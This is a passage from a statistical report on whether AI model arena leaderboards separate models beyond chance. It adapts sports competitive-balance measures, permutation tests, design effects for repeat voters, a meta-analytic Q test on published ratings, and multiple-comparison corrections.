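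Human voters can also favour a position because it is easier to choose. Copilot Arena, a code editor extension, shows two suggested completions, one above the other. Users accept the top one with Tab and the bottom one with Shift+Tab. Chi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Copilot Arena*, randomised the order and recorded which model was on top. Users took a median of 7 seconds to vote, which suggests that they usually considered both.

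*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) kept only the votes for the second completion, because users may accept the first with little comparison. If the order is random, this filter does not bias a test for equal strength, because two equally good models are equally likely to have produced the second completion when it wins.

### Repeat voters

Two votes by the same person are often more alike than votes by two different people. Someone who likes long answers will keep voting for models that write them. Even if tastes in the whole population balance out, so that every model would win half its battles, a small group of voters could lean one way by chance, and collecting more votes from the same people won't correct that.

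Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, the factor by which dependence raises the variance of an average. If each person casts $m$ votes and any two of those votes have a correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

The ISD is multiplied by the square root of this number. The formula comes from adding the variances of $m$ votes and the covariances of all pairs of those votes.

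On DSArena, Sun and colleagues collected 2,038 votes from 779 users, an average of 2.6 each. The correlation between votes by the same user is unknown, but if it is 0.1, the design effect is 1.16 and the votes contain as much information as about 1,750 independent ones. The ISD then rises by 8%, and DSArena's ratio falls from 6.2 to 5.7.

That calculation is too optimistic if some people vote far more than others. When numbers differ, $m$ should be the average over votes instead of the average over people:

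$$m = \frac{\sum_v m_v^2}{\sum_v m_v},$$

where $m_v$ is the number of votes cast by person $v$. Suppose 20 of DSArena's users cast 50 votes each, 279 cast two and 480 cast one. The total is still 2,038 and the average user still casts 2.6 votes. But nearly half of all votes now come from people who cast 50, and $m$ is 25. With the same correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, the votes are worth about 590 independent ones, and the ratio falls to 3.3. Dividing the lower limit of 359 for DSArena's score statistic by 3.4 gives about 105, which is still far above the critical value of 19.7. A ratio of 1.5 would not have survived.

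Heavy voters are common on large arenas too. In the Chatbot Arena data of Chen and colleagues, the most active 1% of voter identifiers cast 22% of the votes on unchanged pairs, or roughly 55 to 70 votes each, compared with an average of about 3. The identifiers come from network addresses, so several people in an office can share one, and one person can have several.

The design effect is only a rough guide for a leaderboard. It assumes that all of a person's votes are equally correlated, but a vote between models A and B may be unrelated to that person's vote between C and D. The important factor for a model's win rate is how often the same people judge that model. Some DSArena users may have chosen the same model many times.

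Votes on the same prompt can also be dependent, because when several judges compare the same two answers, one answer that happens to be poor can lose its model several votes. Liu and colleagues therefore treat all judgements on a prompt as one cluster when they calculate confidence intervals. In simulations, their 95% intervals contained the true value 94.4% to 95.2% of the time. The intervals on DSArena's ratings come from resampling individual votes rather than users, so they are probably somewhat too narrow.

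### A recipe for simulating the baseline

Simulation can handle ties, position and uneven schedules together, without any formula for the ISD. King and Owen simulated football seasons by choosing probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win, then drawing a random number for each match. An arena with random positions allows a simpler method because we can keep the real votes and shuffle only the models' names:

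1. List every battle with its two models, the side each was on, and the result. Treat "both are bad" as a tie.
2. Compute the statistic from the real data. The score statistic $S$ is the best default, and the ASD also works.
3. For each battle, keep the result as it was, such as "left wins" or "tie". Then flip a fair coin to decide which of the two models was on the left.
4. Recompute the statistic from these reassigned battles.
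5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least several thousand times, for example 10,000.
6. Count the simulated values that are at least as large as the real one. Add 1 to this count and to the number of runs, and divide. The result is the p-value.

The same runs also give the ISD. It is the square root of the average squared ASD across the simulations.

This works because the arena chose the sides at random. If voters don't favor either model's answers, the same side would have won had the models been swapped, so every reassignment was as likely as the actual one. The method keeps the number of battles for each pair, the number of ties and any preference for a side, so there is no need to estimate $d$ or $h$. It is not valid if positions were fixed. In that case, the simulation should keep each model's position and make the first answer win a decisive battle with probability $h$.

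### Reversing all of a voter's results together

The recipe tests whether the models' names make any difference to anyone, so it can detect the strong tastes of a few people even if the models are equally popular overall. Testing for a difference in the wider population of voters requires one coin flip for each person instead of one for each battle. If the coin lands heads, all of that person's decisive results are reversed, so that each win becomes a loss, and if it lands tails, they stay as they are. The other steps don't change.

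For example, suppose model A beats model B in 75 of 100 battles. One voter cast 50 of the votes, all for A, and 50 others cast one vote each, splitting 25–25. Flipping a coin for each battle gives a p-value below one in a million, while flipping one for each voter gives 0.56. The only evidence in these votes that A is better comes from one person.

The voter version assumes that different people vote independently and that the identifiers tell them apart. It also assumes that, under the baseline, any set of results from one person is as likely as its exact reverse. Equal popularity on average doesn't guarantee this symmetry, because the totals could also balance if a few heavy voters preferred A and many light voters preferred B. With many voters and none who dominates, the p-value should still be approximately right.

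The test also needs enough voters to produce a small p-value. Reversing every voter's results at once leaves $S$ unchanged, so five voters allow at most 16 different values of $S$, and the p-value can't fall below about 0.06. With six voters, the limit is about 0.03.

Which votes to reverse together depends on what makes them dependent. If many judges vote on each prompt, it is better to reverse all the votes on a prompt together. Some shared influences affect too many votes for this approach to work. When Chen and colleagues estimated the rise in "both are bad" votes, allowing for events that affected everyone in the same week raised their standard error from 0.07 to 0.18 points a month. Their study had enough weeks to do this, at 68, but a new arena may have only a few.

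The voter version requires a file with voter identifiers, so a published table of wins and battles is not enough. The Chatbot Arena log from August 2024 includes a scrambled identifier and a time for each of its 1.8 million battles, and Copilot Arena records a user ID.

### What simulated seasons show about real leagues

Vassoler and Vaz-de-Melo compared 1,539 real seasons from 175 basketball, football, handball and volleyball leagues with perfectly balanced tournaments. Only 5% of the seasons stayed compatible with balance throughout. In the rest, the spread of points eventually became too wide for a balanced league and stayed that way. Football seasons generally took longest to reach that point, which fits other evidence that football results are more random.

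The turning point partly depends on the order of the matches. Vassoler and Vaz-de-Melo therefore developed a second version that removes this effect, and they found some schedules in which shuffling the matches would have made the league look more balanced. *Characterizing and Controlling the Perceived Competitive Balance in Sports Leagues*, a related paper by the same researchers, describes ways to influence how balanced a competition appears by changing only the schedule. On an arena, the date when the leaderboard first separates from chance would also depend on which pairs met early, but the p-value from a fixed set of votes does not depend on their order.

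Vassoler and Vaz-de-Melo's volleyball data also show why a simulation should copy the scoring system. Some leagues give the winner of a 3–2 match two points and the loser one, instead of three and none. Under that system, seasons looked slightly less balanced than when every win counted the same. They suggest that strong teams rarely need five sets to win, so these teams keep more of their points than the simulation assumes. An arena that lets users vote "slightly better" or "much better" would face the same problem if it gave those votes different weights. Shuffling the names while keeping each vote's weight would preserve the mix of narrow and clear wins, but not any tendency for strong models to win more clearly.

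## Choosing a baseline and measuring the size of the spread

A large ratio means that the models almost certainly differ, but the differences may be tiny. The ratio also depends on the number of votes, so on its own it doesn't measure how far apart the models are.

### Why the ratio grows with votes

Suppose every model has $G$ battles on a balanced schedule without ties. Let $\sigma$ be the true spread, the standard deviation of the models' average chances of beating the rest of the field. Luck adds a variance of about $1/(4G)$, so the squared ASD is typically $\sigma^2 + 1/(4G)$. Dividing by the squared ISD, which is $1/(4G)$, gives

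$$\text{RSD}^2 \approx 1 + 4G\sigma^2.$$

This slightly overstates the ratio when some battles are lopsided, because lopsided results vary less than coin flips.

A true spread of 0.02 means a typical model would win about 48% or 52% of its battles. On a large leaderboard, that puts it roughly 14 rating points from the average. The table shows how the ratio changes as the same models collect more votes.

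| Battles per model | ISD (percentage points) | Typical ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 5.0 | 1.08 |
| 2,500 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 50,000 | 0.22 | 9.0 |

For twenty models the 5% critical value is 1.26, so the first leaderboard would usually look like chance and the other two would not. Once the ratio is well above 1, quadrupling the number of votes roughly doubles it. The ratio is therefore a reasonable measure of how well the votes separate the models, but a poor measure of how different the models are.

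### Simulated leagues

Sports economists adopted the ratio largely because they believed it allowed fair comparisons between leagues with different season lengths. King and Owen tested this belief with simulations and later published them in a journal as *Competitive Balance Measures in Sports Leagues* (Owen and King, 2015).

They simulated leagues of 10, 15, 20 and 25 teams in which each pair met between 2 and 10 times. Team strengths fell in equal steps from best to worst, with a total gap of 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75 or 5. To see which gaps were realistic, they fitted a Bradley-Terry-type model to ten Premier League seasons, where the gap averaged about 2.7 and ranged from 1.8 to 3.6. If these strengths are log-odds, the best team beats the worst 92% of the time with a gap of 2.5 and 99% with a gap of 5. They ran 1,000 seasons for each combination, then did the same with a second model that simulated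 winning margins.

In King and Owen's simulations, the ratio did not depend on season length when all teams were equal. With a gap of 2.5, it rose as they added teams or rounds. With a gap of 5 and ten teams, the ratios ran from about 2 to about 6, and those for the shortest season barely overlapped with those for longer ones. They concluded that the ratio controls for season length only when teams are equally strong, in which case there is no imbalance to measure.

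They also compared four leagues with very different gaps and season lengths and found that their ratios overlapped considerably. The last three columns below are new calculations for those leagues that use the Bradley-Terry model without draws or home advantage.

| Gap between best and worst | Teams | Games per team | True spread | Typical ratio | Typical ASD as a share of its maximum |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
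| 1.25 | 10 | 72 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.37 |
| 2.5 | 20 | 38 | 0.17 | 2.2 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 36 | 0.18 | 2.3 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 10 | 18 | 0.26 | 2.3 | 0.85 |

The true spread in the last league is two and a half times that in the first, but the ratios are nearly the same because the first league plays four times as many games. The final column separates the leagues, as King and Owen also found, but it still includes variation from luck, so it is too high in short seasons.

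### Baseball and American football

In *How often does the best team win?*, Michael Lopez, Gregory Matthews and Benjamin Baumer object to comparing sports by this ratio, mainly because it rises with the number of games. This makes it hard to compare the National Football League's 16-game season with baseball's 162-game season. They add that schedules are unbalanced and that home advantage differs between sports. The football schedule also pulls win percentages towards 50%, because teams that finished high in the standings get harder opponents the following year.

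They estimated team strengths from betting odds instead, using games from 2006 to 2016. The odds give a win probability for each game, which contains more information than the result alone. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation of team strength was 0.18 in baseball and 0.56 in football, so football's spread was about three times as wide. By the usual ratio, baseball has the wider spread.

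Subtracting the variance due to luck gives much the same answer as the betting odds. The ratios quoted earlier for 2016, 1.68 for baseball and 1.60 for football, correspond to true spreads of about 0.05 and 0.16. Football was far less balanced than baseball, but its ratio was slightly lower because its season was much shorter.

Doria and Nalebuff (2021), in *Measuring competitive balance in sports*, developed measures that do not depend on season length and found a similar reversal. Under these measures, football moved from the most balanced league to a tie for the least balanced, and baseball became the most balanced.

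### Comparing arenas

An arena's ratio depends on how many matches each model plays as well as on how much the models differ, so arenas with similar true spreads can have very different ratios. DSArena has a ratio of 6.2, and *Age of LLM*, a competition in which models play a strategy game, has a ratio of 1.45, but their estimated true spreads are 0.20 and 0.21. The ratios differ because DSArena's models have 102 to 551 battles each, while those in *Age of LLM* played only 3 to 15 matches. The estimate for *Age of LLM* is very rough, and its win totals alone don't rule out equal strength, but nothing in these figures suggests that its models are closer together than DSArena's.

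Comparing one arena's ratio over time has the same problem, because its vote total keeps growing. If the true spread halves while the number of battles per model quadruples, the ratio stays the same. The ratio could therefore hold steady or rise while the true differences between the arena's models shrink.

Periods can be compared by their true spreads, or by ratios calculated from the same number of battles per model, for example 500 drawn at random from each quarter's votes. Both methods still require similar pairing rules and a similar set of models in each period.

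### Three possible baselines

The equal-strength baseline tests whether the models differ at all. Two other baselines help judge how large the difference is: the most unequal results possible and the smallest difference worth acting on.

#### Complete dominance

Complete dominance means that every model wins all its battles against those ranked below it, which gives the maximum ASD quoted earlier. Owen (2010), in *Limitations of the relative standard deviation of win percentages*, showed that the ratio has a maximum too. If each pair meets $K$ times and there are no ties, it is

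$$\text{RSD}_{\max} = 2\sqrt{\frac{K(N+1)}{12}}.$$

This limit depends heavily on the numbers of competitors and games. It is 2.7 for ten football teams when each pair plays twice, and 19 for ten AI models when each pair is compared 100 times. A ratio of 2.5 is therefore close to complete dominance in the football league but only 13% of the maximum in the arena.

For an uneven schedule, Vassoler and Vaz-de-Melo calculate the maximum ASD by assuming that the team with the most games wins all of them, the team with the second-most games wins all except those against the first, and so on. In the earlier example of three models, where A and B fought each other 80 times and each fought C 10 times, this raises the maximum ASD from 0.41 to 0.47.

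DSArena's true spread of 0.20 is about 64% of the balanced maximum for twelve models, which is 0.31. This percentage is easy to explain, but dividing by the maximum barely changes how leaderboards with ten or more models compare, because their maximum is always between 0.289 and 0.319 on a balanced schedule. The maximum is also an unrealistic standard for an arena because it requires complete dominance, and since people's tastes differ, even a much better model will lose some votes.

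#### The smallest difference that matters

Someone choosing a model usually wants to know whether the gaps are large enough to affect the choice. This requires deciding on the smallest gap that matters. The table shows how often the better model wins at several gaps, and how many direct battles it takes to detect each gap 80% of the time with a test at the 5% level.

| Rating gap | Better model's chance of winning | Decisive battles needed |
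|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 35 | 55.0% | 780 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |

The numbers in the last column come from

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{(p - 0.5)^2},$$

where $p$ is the better model's chance of winning. Halving the gap requires about four times as many battles. If 36% of votes have no winner, as in the Chatbot Arena data described earlier, a 10-point gap takes about 15,000 votes.

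Two models' battles against shared opponents also provide some information about the gap between them. In a balanced arena of a hundred closely matched models, comparing every pair directly at this precision would take about 940,000 decisive battles per model. A Bradley-Terry fit, which also uses shared opponents, needs about 19,000 for the same precision.

We can use the same idea to test the spread of the whole leaderboard. We simulate models whose true spread is $\sigma_0$, the smallest that matters, instead of equal models, and check whether the leaderboard's ratio is larger than nearly all the simulated ones. If the schedule is balanced and the differences between models are small, we can also use a formula, because $(N-1)\,\text{RSD}^2$ then follows a noncentral chi-square distribution, a chi-square distribution shifted upwards to allow for real differences. It has $N-1$ degrees of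 freedom, and its noncentrality, the size of the shift, is $4G(N-1)\sigma_0^2$.

For example, suppose twenty models have 5,000 battles each and a true spread below 0.0144, or roughly 10 rating points, is too small to matter. The ratio then has to exceed about 2.6 instead of 1.26. A ratio of 2 would easily reject equal strength but would not show that the differences are large enough to matter.

The right threshold depends on the decision. A developer choosing between two models at the same price may care about a 10-point difference, but may not care about even a 50-point difference if the higher-rated model costs five times as much. Choosing the threshold before looking at the results is important because it is usually possible to find one afterwards that gives the desired answer.

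The leader's advantage on DSArena is large by any of these standards. Sun and colleagues put Claude Opus 5 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol by 133 points, with a 95% interval from 72.5 to 195.6. Under the rating formula, that interval means Opus 5 would win between 60% and 76% of battles between the two.

### Reporting the true spread and the reliability

Two numbers describe a leaderboard better than the ratio alone. The first is the estimated true spread, which we get by subtracting the variance due to luck:

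$$\hat\sigma = \sqrt{\text{ASD}^2 - \text{ISD}^2}.$$

The second is the reliability mentioned earlier, the share of the variance in win rates that isn't luck:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{ASD}^2 - \text{ISD}^2}{\text{ASD}^2} = 1 - \frac{1}{\text{RSD}^2}.$$

If the ratio is below 1, both estimates are set to zero. The ISD should include the earlier sections' corrections for ties and uneven numbers of battles. The ISD slightly overstates the spread due to chance when models differ, but on DSArena this changes the estimate of the true spread by less than 0.001.

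The true spread estimates how far apart the models would be with unlimited votes. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that their own estimate of this kind had little bias, while the raw ASD overstated the imbalance in leagues with few games.

Reliability is roughly the expected correlation between the win rates from two separate runs of the arena with the same models and schedule. Apart from the choice of divisor, it is one minus the share of luck that Gilbert and Wells describe. Like the ratio, it rises with the number of votes. When the true spread is 0.02, the reliability is about 0.14 with 100 battles per model, 0.80 with 2,500 and 0.99 with 50,000. A reliability of 0.99 therefore doesn't mean the models are far apart.

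The true spread and the reliability both need an interval, especially for small arenas. On a balanced schedule with fairly close models, the interval for the true spread contains every value for which the observed ratio would not be unusually high or low under the noncentral chi-square distribution. Applying $4G\sigma^2/(1+4G\sigma^2)$ to its two ends gives the interval for the reliability. The table shows the results for the earlier example of five models with win rates from 0.40 to 0.60 and for DSArena.

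| Leaderboard | Ratio | True spread (95% interval) | Reliability (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Five models, 20 battles per pair | 1.26 | 0.04 (0 to 0.11) | 0.38 (0 to 0.80) |
| Five models, 80 battles per pair | 2.53 | 0.06 (0.04 to 0.09) | 0.84 (0.64 to 0.92) |
| DSArena | 6.2 | 0.20 (0.18 to 0.22) | 0.97 (0.97 to 0.98) |

The votes in the first row are consistent with identical models, but also with a true spread of 0.11, more than half of DSArena's.

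DSArena's interval is calculated differently because its schedule is uneven. The standard error of the ASD depends on which models were paired, but no set of pairings can raise it much above 0.01. The intervals in the table use that limit.

An analyst who has the individual votes can resample them and recalculate the spread each time. Resampling adds chance variation to that already in the data, so each recalculation has to subtract the squared ISD twice. If some people cast many votes, resampling voters is better than resampling individual votes. In the earlier scenario, where a few heavy users cast nearly half of DSArena's votes, the reliability would fall from 0.97 to about 0.91, while the true spread would barely change.

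Neither number is easy to picture, so it helps to add how often the higher-rated model would win a single battle. Doria and Nalebuff prefer measures based on individual games for a similar reason. For two DSArena models drawn at random, the published ratings imply that the higher-rated one would win about 74% of the time. For a large leaderboard with a true spread of 0.02, the figure would be about 52%.

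### When opponents differ

Subtracting the part of the spread due to luck does not correct for an uneven opponent mix. In the earlier example of two strong and two weak models, the true spread was 0.167, but 80% of the arena's battles were between models of the same class, so the formula would give about 0.05, even with more votes.

High reliability means that the results are repeatable, but they can still be wrong. Reliability could be high in the same arena because a second run with the same pairing rules would distort the win rates in the same way.

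The best way to check whether the mix of opponents affects the spread is to calculate it from Bradley-Terry ratings, which adjust for opponents. Converting DSArena's twelve published ratings into average chances of winning against the rest of the field gives a standard deviation of 0.199, before any correction for luck. The raw win rates give 0.2045, so the mix of opponents makes little difference on DSArena, despite its uneven schedule.

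The true spread also depends on which models take part. Gilbert and Wells point out that if all the players of a game have similar skill, the results will look mostly like luck, even if skill matters a great deal in that game. The six DSArena models ranked fifth to tenth have ratings between 1,400 and 1,481. The spread among them is only about 0.05, and much of that could be luck. Adding a few very weak models to any arena would raise its true spread without separating the leaders any better, so comparisons between arenas should use the same models where possible.

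### Is equal strength the right default?

Equal strength is a good baseline to start with because it requires no judgement about which differences matter, so two analysts with the same votes should get the same p-value. It also avoids assumptions about how strengths are distributed or which opponents each model met. For a new arena with a hundred battles per model, the first thing to find out is usually whether the order could be pure luck, because if it could, there is little point in discussing which model came first.

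The main argument against using equal strength as the baseline is that different models are almost never exactly equal, so the test will reject that baseline once there are enough votes. If the 9.2 million votes on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 were divided evenly among its 427 models, with no ties, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true spread of 0.001. That is less than one rating point, too small to matter when choosing a model.

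This makes equal strength a sensible default baseline for small arenas and for narrow categories with few votes. On a large leaderboard, passing a test against equal strength means very little, so the smallest difference that matters is a better baseline, even though people will disagree about its size. The estimated true spread and its interval are worth reporting in both cases, because readers can compare the interval with their own threshold.

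These baselines can only test the leaderboard as a whole. On DSArena, the test rejects equal strength by a huge margin, yet the sixth- and seventh-ranked models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 4.6-Thinking, are 2 rating points apart, with intervals more than 120 points wide.

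## Finding which models are separated

One very weak model can make a whole leaderboard fail a test of equal strength. Suppose ten models are compared in 20 battles per pair. Nine are equally good, and the tenth loses 80% of its battles. The ratio will typically be about 2.9, more than twice the 5% critical value for ten models, but any ranking among the nine equal models would be due to chance.

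The true spread doesn't reveal the problem either. It is 0.10 in this arena, but ten models with evenly spaced strengths could have the same true spread and nearly the same ratio. Telling the two cases apart requires examining individual models.

### Removing teams until the rest look random

Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2017), in *Luck is Hard to Beat*, developed such a method for sports leagues. It starts from what they call the skill coefficient:

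$$\phi = \frac{s^2 - \sigma^2}{s^2}.$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the teams' final points, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance that luck would produce if all teams were equal. The calculation of $\sigma^2$ uses the season's own shares of home wins, draws and away wins, so it allows for draws and home advantage. Apart from its use of points, $\phi$ is the same as the reliability defined earlier, $1 - 1/\text{RSD}^2$. It is near 0 when teams look equal and approaches 1 as skill outweighs luck. It is negative when teams finish closer together than luck would usually put them.

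Aoki and colleagues simulate the season repeatedly with equally skilled teams on the real schedule to see how far luck alone can move $\phi$. The middle 95% of the simulated values is the range compatible with luck. If a season's $\phi$ lies above that range, the teams differ in skill.

For seasons with $\phi$ above the range, they then remove the team whose points are furthest from the average, whether it is the best or the worst. They delete all of its matches, recalculate the other teams' points, and compute a new $\phi$ and a new simulated range. They repeat this until $\phi$ falls inside the range.

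They applied the method to 1,503 seasons from 198 leagues in 84 countries.

| Sport | Seasons | Seasons compatible with luck | Share of teams removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Basketball | 310 | 0% | 50% |
| Volleyball | 328 | 0.6% | 40% |
| Football | 631 | 7.1% | 19% |
| Handball | 234 | 18.0% | 14% |

In the top Spanish football league, an average of 3.2 of the 20 teams had to be removed per season between 2007 and 2016, compared with 4.9 in the English Premier League. Real Madrid was among the teams removed in all ten seasons and Barcelona in nine. The skill coefficient was about 0.80 in Spain and 0.77 in England, so the Spanish league was slightly more unequal as a whole, even though fewer of its teams had to be removed.

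Aoki and colleagues describe the ranking of the remaining Spanish teams as "essentially a random shuffle", which is a stronger claim than their test supports. Removing three teams leaves 17 with 32 matches each. If we ignore home advantage and assume a quarter of those matches are draws, the test would miss a true spread of 7 percentage points about half the time.

In the National Basketball Association, where teams normally play 82 games, the procedure removed 17 to 25 of the 30 teams. Part of the contrast with football comes from the longer season, which makes smaller differences between teams detectable.

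### The same procedure for an arena

For an arena, the equal-strength score test replaces $\phi$ because models have different numbers of battles and different opponents. The rule for choosing which model to remove also has to change, because a model with few battles can be furthest from the average by luck.

1. Compute the score statistic $S$ for all models, and get its p-value by simulation. If it isn't significant, stop.
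2. Leave out each model in turn, together with all its battles, and recompute $S$.
3. Remove the model whose absence gives the lowest $S$.
4. Recount the remaining models' wins and battles without it.
5. Run the simulation again on the remaining schedule, and go back to step 2 if the result is still significant.

Removing a model from the test requires dropping its battles as well. In the example with nine equal models and one weak one, each of the nine wins 80% of its battles against the weak model, which raises the expected win rate of each to 53.3%. If an analyst deletes the weak model's row but keeps those wins, the ratio for the nine will typically be about 1.3 with 20 battles per pair and about 2.2 with 100. A ratio of 2.2 would look like strong evidence of differences, even though the nine models are identical.

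The number of models removed can differ from the number of unusual models. If an arena has five equally strong models and five equally weak ones, the procedure will tend to remove one group and keep the other, and which group it removes may depend on chance, so it is worth testing the removed models against each other afterwards.

### A version for published ratings

Many leaderboards publish ratings and margins of error but not the votes. A standard test from meta-analysis, where researchers use it to check whether several studies agree, works with those figures. If model $i$ has rating $s_i$ and a 95% margin of error $c_i$, its standard error is $\text{se}_i = c_i/1.96$. The statistic is

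$$Q = \sum_i \frac{(s_i - \bar s)^2}{\text{se}_i^2}, \qquad \bar s = \frac{\sum_i s_i/\text{se}_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\text{se}_i^2}.$$

The average $\bar s$ gives more weight to models with smaller margins. If $k$ models are equally strong and their errors are independent, $Q$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. The quantity $\sqrt{Q/(k-1)}$ corresponds to the RSD.

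IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site, lists the top ten models on Arena's text leaderboard on 30 November, with their margins and vote counts. The ratings match those on Arena's page of 22 November, which omits the margins. The last column was calculated for this report.

| Model | Rating | Votes | Contribution to $Q$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 | 16.7 |
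| Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 | 29.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 | 2.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 | 0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,277 | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,109 | 4.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1502 ± 8 | 5,842 | 1.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 ± 5 | 22,920 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,030 | 6.4 |

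The weighted average is 1506.2 and $Q$ is 67.4, far above the 5% critical value of 16.9. The top ten are therefore not all equally strong, although only 26 points separate first from tenth. Two Google models, Carbon and Argon, account for more than two-thirds of $Q$.

The removal procedure works here too, except that the ratings stay fixed because we can't refit them without the votes. Carbon's rating is furthest from the average, but removing Argon lowers $Q$ more because Argon's is more precise.

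| Models left | $Q$ | 5% critical value | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All ten | 67.4 | 16.9 | 0.00000000005 |
| Without Argon | 34.7 | 15.5 | 0.00003 |
| Without Argon and Carbon | 15.1 | 14.1 | 0.035 |
| Without Argon, Carbon and Muse Wonder | 7.8 | 12.6 | 0.25 |

The case for removing Muse Wonder is weak. A week earlier, IT之家 listed the same ten models with ratings and margins that differed by at most one point. Without Argon and Carbon, those earlier figures give a $Q$ of 12.3 and a p-value of 0.09, so the procedure would have stopped after two removals. Rounding also matters, because a published margin of ±3 could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5.

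Carbon's rating was 1527 in both weeks. Its vote count was 4,262 in the first table and 4,255 in the second, so the two ratings rest on nearly the same votes and the second does not independently confirm the first.

### Correlated ratings

A Bradley-Terry fit estimates all the ratings together, so their errors are correlated, but $Q$ treats them as independent. On a scale that fixes the average rating, the errors sum to zero, so if one model's rating is too high, the others are on average slightly too low, which makes $Q$ too large. Models that often battle each other, or the same outside opponents, tend to have errors in the same direction, which makes $Q$ too small, because those battles measure the gap between the models more precisely than their distance from the rest of the leaderboard.

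For a complete leaderboard of $N$ nearly equal models on a balanced schedule, only the first effect remains, and $Q$ is too large by a factor of $N/(N-1)$. The excess is 11% for ten models and negligible for 427. If the errors of the top ten on Arena were all the same size and had the most negative correlation possible for ten models, $-1/9$, the correct $Q$ would be about 61 instead of 67.

Anyone who has the votes can avoid the problem by using the full covariance matrix $C$ of the ratings:

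$$Q = (As)^{\top}\left(A C A^{\top}\right)^{-1}(As),$$

where $s$ lists the ratings and the matrix $A$ turns them into differences from the first model.

Repeat voters could also make the published margins too narrow if those margins treat all votes as independent. Dividing $Q$ by 3.4, the design effect from the pessimistic DSArena scenario, would reduce it to about 20, which is still significant. Some of the later steps in the removal table would no longer be significant after this correction.

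### What choosing the top ten does to the result

The top ten are the models with the highest ratings, not a random group. When many models are equally strong, this selection makes $Q$ too small.

Suppose a leaderboard has 100 equally strong models with the same margin of error. The ten highest ratings all come from the upper tail of the same bell curve, so they lie close together. Given the eleventh-highest rating, the ten above it behave like random draws from the part of the curve above it. The eleventh is typically about 1.25 standard errors above the average, and the variance of that part of the curve is only 0.17 times the variance of the whole. $Q$ for the top ten therefore averages about 1.6, compared with 9 for ten models chosen at random. If the leaderboard had 20 equal models instead of 100, $Q$ for the top ten would average about 3.4.

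The selection therefore can't explain a $Q$ of 67, but it weakens the evidence from low values of $Q$. The p-value of 0.25 for the last seven models is probably too high, because the procedure removed the models that differed most.

Selection works the other way if we pick two models because they are far apart, as in the earlier five-model example. It also makes the top model's rating, such as 1527 ± 10, more likely to be too high than too low, especially if the model has few votes.

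### Raw rank and rank spread

Besides the rank spread described earlier, Arena gives each model a raw rank, which is its position by rating, without ties. If model $i$'s confidence interval runs from $L_i$ to $U_i$, the best and worst ranks in its spread are

$$\text{best}_i = 1 + \#\{j \ne i : L_j > U_i\}, \qquad \text{worst}_i = 1 + \#\{j \ne i : U_j > L_i\},$$

where # means the number of models that meet the condition. The best rank assumes that the model's true rating is at the top of its interval and every rival's is at the bottom. The worst rank assumes the opposite.

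Carbon's interval on 30 November ran from 1517 to 1537. Argon, Neon and Muse Wonder had intervals that reached above 1517, so Carbon could be as low as fourth.

Rank spreads are easy to understand, but two models whose intervals overlap can still differ significantly. The standard error of the difference between two independent ratings is $\sqrt{\text{se}_i^2 + \text{se}_j^2}$, which is smaller than the sum of their standard errors. If both margins are ±5, the intervals stop overlapping at a gap of 10 points, but a gap of 7.1 points is significant at the 5% level for a pair chosen in advance.

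For example, the intervals for Argon (1515 to 1525) and Muse Wonder (1506 to 1518) overlap, but the 8-point gap between the two models has a standard error of 4.0, which gives a p-value of about 0.045.

Arena goes further and calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can happen even when their rating intervals don't. In Arena's mid-November table, the second-ranked model, which IT之家 identifies as Argon, was rated 1522 ± 5 and had a rank spread of 1 to 3. Claude Opus 5.5 was rated 1507 ± 6 and had a spread of 3 to 10. Both spreads include third place, so the two models were tied under Arena's definition, although a test of that pair alone gives a p-value of about 0.0002.

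### Correcting for many comparisons

Testing every pair of models separately can produce false positives. Ten models form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equal, an average of about two pairs would still appear significant at the 5% level. At least one pair would appear significant more than half the time.

Requiring that two models' intervals not overlap is stricter, but on a large leaderboard it still separates some equally strong models by chance. For two equally strong models with equally wide intervals, the chance of no overlap is about 0.56%. This is roughly the threshold a Bonferroni correction gives for nine comparisons, such as a leader against nine other models. On a leaderboard of 427 equally strong models, about 500 of the 90,951 pairs would have separate intervals by chance.

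The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 45 pairs, two models count as separated only if their p-value is below 0.0011. This keeps the chance of even one false separation at 5% or less, however the tests are correlated. The table shows the gap the correction requires between two ratings with margins of ±5.

| Comparisons | Gap needed, in standard errors | Gap needed, in rating points |
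|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.96 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 2.77 | 10.0 |
| 45 | 3.26 | 11.8 |
| 90,951 | 5.01 | 18.1 |

Holm's method gives the same protection and detects at least as many differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next smallest with 0.05/44, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and is designed to keep false separations below 5% of those reported, on average. It suits someone who wants a list of probable differences and can accept a few mistakes.

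These rules give very different answers for the top ten on 30 November.

| Rule for calling a pair separate | Pairs out of 45 |
|---|---:|
| Test each pair at 5% without correction | 22 or 23 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | 17 |
| Rating intervals don't overlap | 13 |
| Holm or Bonferroni at 5% | 12 |
| Rank spreads don't overlap | 0 |

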